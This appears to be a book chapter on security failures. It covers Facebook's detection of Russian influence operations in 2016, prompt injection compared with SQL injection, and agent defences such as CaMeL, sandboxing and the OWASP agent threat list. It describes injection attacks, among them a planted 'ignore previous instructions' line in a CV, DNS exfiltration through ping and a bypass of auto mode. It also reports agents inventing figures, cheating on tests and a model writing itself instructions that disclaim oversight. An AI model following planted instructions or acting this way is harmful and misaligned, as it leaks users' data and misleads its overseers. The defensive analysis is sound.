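Early in the 2016 campaign, the team noticed activity from accounts it had tied to APT28, a hacking group the US government links to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The hackers were targeting employees of the major political parties. Stretch testified that this "fell into the normal categories" of hostile activity the team monitored. The team warned the people at highest risk and reported the hackers to law enforcement.

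Later that summer, the people behind accounts related to APT28 created fake personas under the name DCLeaks and used them to pass stolen material to journalists, a tactic the team had not seen before. Facebook removed the personas. So the team could recognise a propaganda effort, at least when it came from hackers it was already following.

No such trail led to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. But the company was publicly known. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) credits *The Guardian* and *The New York Times Magazine* with describing it to Western readers in 2015. In 2016, Facebook even took down an IRA Page (a public profile for a cause, business or group) called "Black Matters US". Whatever the reason for the removal, it did not lead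 Facebook to the people behind the Page. The IRA replaced it with one called "BM", which became one of its ten most active Pages.

### A wider definition of security

In their April 2017 paper, Weedon and colleagues wrote that Facebook had needed to expand its "security focus" to cover attempts to manipulate civic debate. They defined an information operation as action by a government or organised group to distort political sentiment, usually for a strategic purpose. They distinguished this from false news, which people may write for money or share without malice. An information operation can use true material, including stolen emails.

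Under this definition, the content might be true, or might be an opinion that many real people held, so Facebook would judge accounts by their behaviour, such as posting the same text repeatedly. Automation was a poor clue because the team found that people ran most of the fake accounts by hand, which required language skills and some knowledge of local politics. Spammers give up when their work becomes unprofitable, but Facebook couldn't rely on that here because a government may be willing to lose money.

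The paper's case study was the 2016 election. Hackers had stolen information from systems outside Facebook, and people then created websites to host it and fake personas to draw attention to it. Separately, fake accounts promoted related themes. Weedon and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had compromised a Facebook account as part of this activity. They estimated that content from the accounts involved made up less than 0.1% of the total reach of civic content on Facebook between September and December 2016.

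That estimate could include only operations Facebook knew about, and according to the Senate committee, the company had not yet uncovered the IRA's main activity. The analytics firm Graphika found that the volume of IRA advertising on Facebook peaked in April 2017, the month the paper came out, according to Courthouse News.

### The numbers come out

According to Silicon Republic's *From bots to George Soros* (2017), Facebook still maintained on 20 July 2017 that it had seen no evidence of Russians buying advertisements on the site. On 6 September, Stamos (2017) announced that Facebook had found some. Stretch gave fuller figures that November, and the Senate committee later analysed data Facebook had provided.

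| | Stamos, September 2017 | Stretch, November 2017 | Senate Intelligence Committee, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on ads | about $100,000 | about $100,000 | about $100,000 |
| Ads | about 3,000 | more than 3,000 | 3,393 |
| Accounts and Pages | about 470 in total | about 120 Pages | data on 81 Pages |
| Free posts on Facebook | not given | more than 80,000 | about 61,500 |
| Posts on Instagram | not given | about 120,000 | about 116,000 |
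| Americans who saw an ad | not given | 11.4 million | 11.4 million |
| People who may have seen Page content | not given | 126 million | up to 126 million |

The committee concluded that the ads were a minor part of the campaign, although early press coverage concentrated on them. The IRA's operating costs were about $1.25 million a month, so two years of Facebook ads cost less than it spent in three days. Half of the ads cost under $3 each, and about a quarter were never shown to anyone. The free posts played a much larger part, drawing about 76 million likes, shares and other responses on Facebook and 187 million on Instagram, which Facebook owned.

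### Harm without a break-in

An IRA employee would invent an American persona and set up a Page for a cause, such as Texan secession or opposition to police brutality. Cheap ads brought in followers. The Page mixed posts about pride in the followers' group with posts meant to make them angry, and the followers shared these with their friends. Facebook's software sometimes recommended IRA material to people who followed similar Pages.

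The IRA also used Facebook's events feature. In May 2016 its "Heart of Texas" Page, which eventually had over 250,000 followers, called a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Another IRA Page, "United Muslims of America", called a rally in support of Islam at the same place and time. Both crowds turned up and shouted at each other while local news crews filmed. The IRA spent $200 promoting the two events.

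The Senate committee wrote that the operatives used nearly all of Facebook's features "exactly as it was engineered to be used". As with Cohen's virus on a machine that enforced the secrecy rules, the individual steps looked legitimate. The person typing the password had created the account, and the Page contained no malware. A team that counted break-ins had nothing to count. (AI agents can leave the same gap when they exceed their authority without breaking a control.)

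The campaign did break one important rule, the ban on fake accounts, and Facebook relied on that rule when it removed the Pages. But readers could not see the violation in the posts, many of which a real Texan could have written. Stretch said the posts would have been controversial even from authentic American accounts, and that the foreign actors and fake accounts made them unacceptable. The committee warned that influence operations were already adapting, in some cases by complying with the companies' terms of service. The fake-account rule would not help against those operations either.

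### Other reasons for the delay

In Valley News' *Not only Facebook must change*, a column Stamos wrote after leaving Facebook, he said that technology companies were so focused on sophisticated attacks that they "overlooked less advanced but still effective propaganda operations". CyberScoop's *Facebook’s former security boss embarks on apology tour* quotes him as saying that combating organised propaganda "was nobody's job at Facebook" in 2016.

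Stamos was a security chief explaining his own team's failure, so he had some reason to prefer an honest oversight as the explanation. That explanation also doesn't fit well with FRONTLINE's *Alex Stamos*, an interview in which he said Facebook had a dedicated team studying how governments used the site to cause harm, including through disinformation. His example was the removal of IRA accounts that operated inside Russia. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sandberg (2018), told the Senate that in April 2018 the company took down more than 270 Pages and accounts aimed mainly at Russian speakers. If Stamos meant those, his example is weak evidence about 2016. Stretch's admission about the detection tools is better evidence of an oversight, though he was also speaking for the company.

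Political caution may have slowed disclosure. The April 2017 paper did not name Russia, and said only that Facebook's data did not contradict the US intelligence director's attribution. Facebook's *New York Times Update* (2018) explained that the director was best placed to identify the source, and admitted that the company had been too slow to spot Russian interference. Stamos called Facebook's public position after the election "minimization and denial", but wrote that nobody had told him not to examine Russian activity.

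The security team's findings may also have failed to reach Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In PBS NewsHour's *Did Facebook merely deflect after realizing Russian disinformation*, the reporter Sheera Frenkel said that when Zuckerberg dismissed as crazy the idea that the site had influenced voters, members of the team realised their work was not getting through to him. By then, however, they had found mostly the hackers, so even if their work had reached him, he would have known about APT28 but not the IRA.

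A harsher explanation is commercial. FRONTLINE's *The Facebook Dilemma (Part One)* (2018) found that Facebook's "relentless pursuit of growth" took priority over multiple warnings about its effects on privacy and democracy. The IRA's $100,000 can't have tempted a company of that size, but growth could have mattered less directly, because Facebook wanted everyone to do what the IRA was doing, which was to build an audience and get people to respond. Checking who was behind each Page would also have inconvenienced honest users. Facebook didn't promise to add more than 1,000 ad reviewers and require political advertisers to document their identities until after the scandal. This explanation is hard to separate from the one Stamos gave, because a company's idea of what its security team is for depends partly on what it is willing to pay for.

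However, government agencies, which had no advertising to sell, did not do much better. In October 2016 the FBI had a contractor look for Russian influence on Twitter. The contractor analysed a network of 13 accounts and their followers, but the bureau apparently told Twitter nothing before the election. The Senate committee found the outsourcing "troubling", because it suggested that the FBI either lacked resources or did not think the work deserved a more permanent arrangement. Facebook exchanged more information with law enforcement but had to make the first contact itself. Even the intelligence agencies' assessment of January 2017 mentioned the IRA only in passing. Stamos complained that the agencies had provided no "actionable intelligence" about Russia's plans, and contrasted the United States with France and Germany, where technology companies could work with a single cyber-defence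 agency.

The team's focus on hacking best explains why it caught the GRU and missed the IRA in the same year. Commercial pressure and split responsibility help explain why nobody had widened that focus earlier, and caution probably made the public wait longer to find out.

### How much the campaign changed

The 126 million figure is an estimate of how many people may have had at least one item from an IRA Page in their News Feed (the list of stories Facebook shows each user) over two years. Stretch put IRA content at about one item in 23,000. The average American user received roughly 220 stories a day, so an IRA item would appear about once every 105 days. Followers of a Page like "Blacktivist" would have seen far more IRA items, and most users fewer.

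Much of the material also seems poorly suited to swinging an election. Of 1,519 ads that people saw before the vote, 77 named Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, and 56% of all ad views came after the vote. The committee concluded that the IRA favoured Trump but spent most of its effort aggravating social divisions, especially over race. It quoted a former FBI agent who called Russia's efforts "the most effective and efficient influence campaign in world history". Counts of views and likes can't support that claim, because they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The two crowds in Houston are better evidence of an effect, though only on a small scale.

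The Russian operation that spread stolen emails, which Facebook's security team partly caught, may have had more influence than the propaganda operation the team missed. Stamos pointed out that major news outlets had published thousands of stories based on the emails, and that Facebook could have blocked this material only by banning articles from papers such as *The Washington Post*.

### What nobody had thought to look up

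Facebook's security categories were based on the assumption that an attacker would take something, such as a password, private data or money. APT28 did, and the usual defences, such as warnings and two-factor authentication, were sensible protection against it, but they were irrelevant to the IRA, which used its own accounts. Removing fake accounts was a more adaptable response. After engineers applied what they had learned from 2016, Facebook disabled more than 30,000 accounts before the French election of 2017 and tens of thousands before the German one, though these totals don't show how many were political.

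Nobody had logged the information needed to trace a virus to its author on the systems Cohen studied, but Facebook had kept much of what it needed. In 2017 its staff could reconstruct the IRA's posts and purchases back to 2015, and the committee found that the IRA had paid for almost all the ads in roubles. Stretch called currency a weak signal by itself, but it could have prompted someone to check which Pages belonged together. Facebook had the billing records in 2016, but nobody on its security team had a reason to search them for propaganda. Its records could not show, then or later, what users had believed before they saw the posts.

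## Prompt injection and its comparison with SQL injection

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in what a language model reads, and the model follows them. This is much closer to what security teams expect than the Russian Pages on Facebook were, because the outsider gets a system to do something its owner never authorised. The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers have learned to prevent. It suggests that they can prevent prompt injection the same way, but so far they can't.

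### A web form that gave orders to a database

Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the magazine *Phrack*, the hacker rain.forest.puppy (1998) showed how website visitors could add their own commands. Many web pages built their commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, and Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would run two commands sent together. According to the article, a colleague reported this to Microsoft, which answered that it was not a problem. That is only one side's account, and Microsoft may have meant that running several commands at once was a feature and the web pages were at fault.

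Suppose a company's website has a box where visitors type an employee's name to get a phone number. The code behind the page puts what they type between two quote marks:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = '...'
```

If a visitor types `Lee`, the database looks up Lee. If the visitor types `x'; DROP TABLE staff; --`, the database receives this:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'x'; DROP TABLE staff; --'
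```

The visitor's quote mark ends the name early, and the semicolon ends the lookup. A second command then deletes the staff table. The two hyphens make the database ignore the leftover quote mark.

The fix, a parameterised query, is to send the command and the visitor's text separately:

```
command:  SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?
value:    x'; DROP TABLE staff; --
```

The database works out what the command does before it uses the value. The command performs one lookup, and the question mark stands for a value to compare with each name in the table. No employee has the name `x'; DROP TABLE staff; --`, so the lookup finds nothing and the table is not deleted. Visitors can type whatever they like without changing what the command does. The fix for format-string bugs also keeps an outsider's text out of the template.

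The attack stayed common even though the *Phrack* article had already recommended a remedy, which was to pass the visitor's text as a parameter. Litchfield, in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, blamed developers who misunderstood the problem or had never heard of it. In eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009), an IBM researcher said that criminals had worked out how to use the attack broadly only in the past year or year and a half. ITPro's *Timeline* describes an automated attack in April 2008 that affected half a million web pages, for which Microsoft denied responsibility. In *The History of SQL Injection* (2015), which identifies rain.forest.puppy as Jeff Forristal, Motherboard was still asking why such an easily prevented attack caused some of the biggest breaches.

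### How prompt injection got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted the results of asking GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, to translate some text from English to French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the model's directions and write "Haha pwned!!". GPT-3 followed it, even when Goodside warned in the request that the text might contain a trick.

The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed calling this prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He saw an "obvious parallel" with SQL injection, since in both cases a program combines an outsider's text with its own instructions. Willison later acknowledged that someone else had drawn the same parallel and used the same name in May.

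The parallel also suggested a remedy to Willison, who wanted to send GPT-3 the instruction and the data separately and have it treat them differently, as in a parameterised query. Mary Hesse would call this part of the analogy neutral, because nobody had yet checked whether it held. The early checks went badly. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input separately but still followed instructions in the input. Goodside tried putting the text in quote marks in a fixed format, and another user quickly got round it. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that parameters for prompts looked extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to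 build with current models.

By then the name had stuck, and it misled two groups in different ways. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, complained that people unfamiliar with SQL injection took the term to mean typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. That is jailbreaking, in which users try to get round a model's rules with no third party involved. People who knew SQL injection understood the attack but expected the wrong defence. In an April 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Willison said he regretted the name "a little bit" and called it misleading because it makes people think they can reuse the solution to SQL injection.

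### The same attack on a language model

A recruiter's screening software is a good comparison with the phone directory. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

1. The software starts with the recruiter's instruction, which is to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements.
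2. It adds the text of a candidate's CV. The candidate has hidden a line there that says to ignore previous instructions and approve this CV for interview.
3. The software cuts the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a number. The model receives a single list of numbers.
4. From the whole list, the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again.
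5. The model's developers trained it on many examples in which an instruction comes first and a helpful response follows. An instruction to approve the CV therefore makes "approved" a likelier continuation, wherever in the list that instruction stands. If the model produces it, the software books the interview.

Both systems take an input that combines a part the developer wrote, q, with a part that came from outside, v. With a parameterised query, the database computes plan(q) and then applies it to v, so no choice of v can change the plan. A language model computes P(next token | q, v). Because q alone never fixes what the model will do with v, a prompt has no equivalent of the question mark that marks the place for v in a parameterised query.

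Developers can help by adding markers to show where the outside text starts and ends. But the markers are also tokens, and the model follows them only as reliably as its training makes it. Willison (2025) quotes the security writers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan as saying that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". Research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell suggests that models partly judge who is speaking by style. Willison reports in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that they reworded attacks written in the style of a model's own reasoning so that they no longer sounded like it. The meaning was the same to a human reader, but the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

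Someone may yet build a model that reliably keeps instructions and data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, lists this as an open problem. However, strict separation would make agents less useful, because they sometimes need to follow instructions in the material they read. An agent using an unfamiliar tool, for example, needs to do what the manual says. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works through the same mechanism as prompt injection. Whether an agent should follow a new instruction depends on who wrote it and how far it changes the task. Developers defending against SQL injection did not have to make this judgment, because any command that a visitor entered into a phone directory, for instance, was unwelcome.

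### The NCSC's objection, and a confused compiler

David C calls the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous". In his experience, many security professionals who know web applications assume that the two attacks are alike, and he worries that this will lead them to choose the wrong defences. SQL injection has a fix that removes the cause. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection never will, so a company that waits for one, or buys a product that claims to be one, will leave its system exposed. (The security foundation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among risks to applications built on language models.)

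He suggests instead thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

The company in Hardy's story, Tymshare, rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. The compiler did, so it overwrote the bills with debugging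 information.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file and didn't break into anything. The compiler was acting for both the company and the customer, and it used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request. Hardy proposed that customers supply a file's name along with their own permission to write to it. The compiler would use that permission for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, so a customer without permission to write to the billing file couldn't have used the compiler to do it.

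This remedy works because the compiler's code handles the two files in separate places, so a programmer can attach a different permission to each. In the CV example, the recruiter's wishes and the candidate's reach the model in one list, and no line of code determines which it follows. The word "inherently" marks this difference from an ordinary confused deputy, which has a bug that someone can fix. David C argues that with a language model, people can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He advises designers to assume that an attacker might control every tool the model can use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

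This is less pessimistic than it may sound, because "inherently" applies to the model and not to everything around it. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. This is close to Hardy's remedy, applied from outside to the whole model at once. Kenneth Biba's 1977 report on integrity had already considered a similar policy, in which a program's level falls to that of the least trusted file it has read. Like Biba's other rules, that policy would have made programs less useful.

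David C keeps only the historical part of the SQL comparison. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of websites that mostly lacked protection, and a decade of breaches led to better habits. He warns that a similar wave of attacks may follow now that companies are adding AI to most of their applications. The conditions look similar, and prompt injection has no complete fix that companies could adopt late. However, Willison said in an April 2026 interview that he had predicted a prompt injection disaster every six months for three years, and it hadn't happened.

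### How well models resist

The quiet may be partly because models have become much harder to trick. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge to extract a secret from an AI assistant by sending it email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. That August, Anthropic published results from a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Across 72 prompt injection scenarios and 720 attempts, no attack worked against three of its models running in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews each action before the agent takes it.

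Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result. If those attempts were independent and typical of future attacks, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But future attacks may not be typical, because attackers look for weaknesses, as they did with Rowhammer, and David C notes that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Even if the success rate stays fixed, repeated attempts raise the risk. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts. This is why Willison considers 99% a failing grade in security.

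*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly bypassed defences that depend on a model, whether these train the model to ignore instructions in data, mark the data, or screen it with a second model. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The attack got the agent to download an archive and run code that loaded a hidden malicious file. In a few runs, the agent detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

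A reader then objected that this was not prompt injection, since the model never followed instructions from the website, and Willison agreed. The attacker had instead manipulated the agent's environment. A team that measured safety only with prompt injection tests could have had a perfect score and missed this attack.

Asking a person to approve each step is a poor substitute. Anthropic inserted a clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. By the company's figures, auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, far more than the testers did, but it would still have let through about one in nine.

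### Moving the boundary outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that any model will sometimes request the wrong action, whether because of an attacker, an error or misaligned aims. Operating system designers have long assumed the same about programs, so they rely on a small piece of trusted software, the reference monitor, rather than trying to make every program trustworthy. The monitor checks each request against a written policy and refuses what the policy forbids. Because it is ordinary code with fixed rules, a cleverly worded email can't change its decision.

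Under least privilege, the policy doesn't let an assistant that sorts email open the payroll file, because it has no need to. Isolation puts the agent and the code it runs in a sandbox. Both depend on the monitor covering every route, and people overlook some. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it let `ping` run without approval because that command seems only to check whether another computer responds. However, `ping` first looks up the other computer's name, and the lookup goes to whoever runs that domain. Text planted in a code file could therefore make the agent send a secret key to an attacker by including it in a name on the attacker's domain.

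Even a perfect sandbox leaves a problem when an agent needs kinds of access that are dangerous together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text and the ability to send information out. An email assistant has all three by design. Removing any one prevents data theft, and the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove. In 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outgoing network requests. OpenAI says planted text can still affect an answer but is much less likely to cause a data leak.

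Information-flow tracking is more selective. Software labels each piece of data with its origin and the people who may see it, and the labels stay with the data as it moves. A rule can then allow the assistant to send email in general but not to send a salary figure to an address that came from a stranger's message. Language models make this difficult because everything in their input can affect everything in their output, so the safe choice is to give the output every label found on any of the inputs. After a few steps every item has every label, and the rules either block everything or provide no protection.

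### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich that avoids much of this by letting ordinary code handle the data. CaMeL uses two models with different jobs. Suppose Dana tells her assistant to send the quarterly report to the address in Priya's last email.

1. The first model sees Dana's request and no emails. It writes a short program that finds Priya's last email, extracts an address from it, finds the report and sends the report to that address.
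2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to the second model. This model has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from Priya's email, and the report as something that only Dana's colleagues may read.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy. If the address belongs to a colleague, the report goes out. If not, the interpreter stops or asks Dana.

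Suppose an attacker gets into Priya's account and writes an email telling the assistant to forward all of Dana's password resets. The second model may well follow the instruction, but it can't send email, and the program has no step for forwarding password resets. The planted text can still make the second model return the attacker's address, which is why the labels matter as well as the fixed plan. The design restores something like plan(q) from the parameterised query, because the plan comes from Dana's request alone and the outside text only supplies values.

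Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings. The design completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. That is a modest reduction in exchange for a guarantee, but the guarantee is only that the interpreter enforces its policies, and someone still has to write policies that suit the user.

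The design also suits some requests better than others. If Dana writes "do whatever Priya asks in her last email", the first model can't plan the steps, because they are in an email it isn't allowed to read. Asking Dana frequent questions would bring back the problem of the tired reviewer. In his April 2026 interview, Willison praised CaMeL for not assuming that anyone can fix prompt injection, but said he had not yet seen a good implementation.

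### Treating agents like operating systems

CaMeL borrows a few ideas from systems security. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) maps AI agents onto operating systems much more completely. The language model corresponds to a computer's user, whom the system doesn't trust. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. The agent's tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the model's context (the text available to it) corresponds to memory.

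They used this mapping to find weaknesses in OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines, and in three similar agents. They tried 16 attacks, some through messages and some through malicious add-ons, with up to three tries at each. All 16 worked on OpenClaw. Eleven worked on NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a protective container, and seven each worked on IronClaw and Nanobot, though a few attacks did not apply to those two. All four agents let one user read another's data and sent messages to people they were not authorised to contact. An operating system would normally keep users from reading each other's data by giving each user separate memory, but these agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

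The mapping was useful where an agent had a proper sandbox. Nanobot blocked all five attacks aimed at the sandbox and NemoClaw blocked four, while OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, blocked none. Changing the underlying model made little difference in a further test on IronClaw. So the old defences carry over, as file permissions did in the payroll case, because they don't depend on why a component makes a request.

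Other parts of the mapping fit less well. Memory protection can stop a computer from running data as code, but nothing does this reliably inside a model's context. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the policy is harder to write for an agent. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's task can change with each request. An agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project should be able to write in that issue's comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read and no longer needs to write. The system has to work out these permissions from plain English, and if a language model does this, part of the protection is again probabilistic.

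It can also be hard to decide where to put the check. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks is of little use because the same click can close a window or approve a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, which show what the click will do.

A more basic objection is that a capable enough agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that agents have already done so, but attributes this to incomplete enforcement rather than to the principles. That is a fair defence of the principles, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to build the enforcement, which the paper acknowledges is difficult, particularly when it relies on large, general-purpose services.

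### What a permitted action is for

Suppose all this works and is applied to the employee's agent that went looking for salary figures. The agent can read last year's budget and write this year's, but it can't open the payroll file, use anyone else's account or send anything outside the company. It needs a figure for travel, doesn't find one, and enters a plausible number it made up. The reference monitor allows this because a permitted program is writing to a permitted file. No secret has leaked, but the budget is wrong, and no access rule would have prevented the error.

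Someone could add a rule for each such case, but many of these rules would need to refer to the purpose of an action. A ban on editing tests would stop a programming agent from cheating on them, but it would also stop the agent from updating a test when the requirements had changed. The user wants the agent to edit tests only for good reasons. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, formal policy languages can't express even words like "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context. A second model could judge the agent's reasons, but its verdicts would have the same weakness as any other defence that depends on a model. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what the user meant, and it leaves deceptive behaviour within models outside its scope.

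The operating-system mapping hides the problem slightly, because it puts the model in the user's place. On an ordinary computer, users can do what they like with their own files, so the system has no reason to check whether deleting an essay is wise. But an agent can delete an essay that a person wanted to keep, and Pirch and colleagues' table has no row for that person.

A monitor's log would list the deletion as a permitted action, so an investigator would also need the user's request to see that it was a mistake. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, perhaps including all of the model's inputs and outputs, as well as its tool use. His aim is to catch attackers, but the same records would help with the invented travel figure. They would have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. Pirch and colleagues managed to tamper with the log files of three of the four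 agents they tested.

An OpenAI report that Willison described in September 2026 shows how little the name "prompt injection" would help an investigator in some cases. When an agent has filled its context, it writes a summary and continues from that. During training, an OpenAI model that was adding a feature to some software ended one of these summaries with instructions to itself. It wrote that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not answer to corporations or governments. No outsider had planted these instructions. The model then resumed the coding task, OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour during that run, and a later summary left the instructions out.

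## Industry lists of AI agent threats, and misbehaviour without an attacker

An investigator looking for a better name than "prompt injection" for a model that writes itself instructions would probably turn to one of the security industry's threat lists, several of which now cover AI agents. Most of the categories in these lists began as kinds of attack, and the lists differ in how far they allow for harm that no attacker causes.

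### From websites to agents

The security foundation OWASP became known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, which has long included injection attacks. It later used the same format for applications built on language models and, in December 2025, for agents. When it announced the agent list, OWASP (2025) said the work had taken more than a year and involved over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies.

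Some of the contents carried over along with the format. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), by one of the agent list's leaders, presents that list alongside the 2025 list for language models. Both lists include poisoned data and supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component before the victim uses it. The agent list's entry on identity and privileges gives the example of a confused deputy, the problem Norm Hardy described in a compiler. Its entry on code execution keeps the abbreviation RCE, for remote code execution, from ordinary software security.

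MITRE, the contractor where Bell, LaPadula and Biba worked, maintains a different kind of list, the ATT&CK catalogue. It breaks an intrusion into tactics, which are the intruder's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. A newer catalogue, ATLAS, extends this to AI systems. An analyst could use some of these terms to describe the agent that found the payroll file, because a search through shared folders looks much the same whoever runs it. But the analyst would have nothing to enter under the tactic "initial access", because the employee had let the agent in.

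*Rogue AI*, published by the security company Trend Micro in 2024, pointed out that OWASP's language-model list at the time had no entry for misalignment. ATLAS covered ways for attackers to subvert a model, such as prompt injection, but did not address rogue AI directly. In an earlier post, Trend Micro had divided rogue AI into malicious systems that an attacker installs, systems that an attacker subverts, and accidental cases caused by human error or the limits of the technology.

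Trend Micro was right about the missing entry, but the same OWASP list did include Excessive Agency, which covers models that do damage because they have too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act. The 2025 edition kept that entry and also listed Misinformation, in which false but credible answers mislead users. Neither requires an attacker, so OWASP already covered some accidents before it wrote a list for agents. However, Excessive Agency is mainly about what developers let a model do, and much less about what the model tends to do with that freedom.

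### Ten entries and their attackers

The table paraphrases the one-line definitions on Sotiropoulos's summary slide. The third column gives a judgement about whether the definition would still make sense without an attacker, and the last column describes the example on each entry's own slide.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Attacker needed? | Attacker in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers change an agent's goals through the text it reads | Yes | Yes, one who hides an instruction in an email |
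| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent misuses legitimate tools, through manipulated prompts or control of privileges | Not strictly | Yes, one whose request gets valid records deleted |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Loose delegation gives an agent authority it should not have | Not strictly | Yes, one who exploits a leaked access token |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Poisoned or impersonated tools and models compromise an agent | Yes | Yes, one who alters a tool's output |
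| Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted prompts or poisoned inputs lead to unsafe code | Yes | Yes, one who controls a web page |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Adversaries plant false knowledge in what an agent remembers | Yes | Yes, one who corrupts long-term memory |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents do not verify messages, so someone can alter or replay them | Yes | Yes, one who registers a fake agent |
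| Cascading Failures | One fault or malicious event spreads between agents | No | Optional: the false alert may be an error or a plant |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Attackers exploit people's trust in an agent | Yes | Implied by a poisoned memory and a fraudulent payment |
| Rogue Agents | "Compromised or malicious agents" depart from their goals, collude or copy themselves | Unclear | No |

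On this reading, six definitions require an attacker, one clearly doesn't, and three are ambiguous. Eight of the ten examples involve an attacker, at least by implication.

OWASP's wording is sometimes looser elsewhere. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, describes trust exploitation as polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. The agent that invented a travel figure for next year's budget would fit that description if someone approved the budget because it looked professional.

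The example on the cascading failures slide involves no attacker. A security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting systems down. But the slide's explanation of how such failures happen is almost word for word the one for memory poisoning, including the attackers who plant false content. Cascading failures are the only kind on the list that plainly don't need attackers, yet readers would learn from the slide that attackers cause them, probably because of a copying error.

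The model that wrote itself instructions in a summary is harder to classify. The Memory and Context Poisoning category fits the mechanism quite well, but its definition begins with adversaries, and here the model wrote the text.

### What counts as a rogue agent

Misbehaviour that originates in the model fits most obviously under Rogue Agents, but Sotiropoulos's slides define that entry in two ways. The summary slide describes "compromised or malicious agents" that act as "autonomous insider threats". That slide is labelled "Release Candidate", so it may preserve draft wording. The entry's own slide describes the agent as "misaligned or compromised" and gives the causes as repeated injections, behavioural drift or compromised components. The launch post refers to "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

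Trend Micro uses "malicious" for AI that an attacker has installed, though the word could also mean that an agent has harmful aims of its own. Under Trend Micro's meaning, the agent that opened the payroll file would not be rogue, because nobody had compromised it or built it to do harm. It might be rogue if the term were defined as "misaligned" instead.

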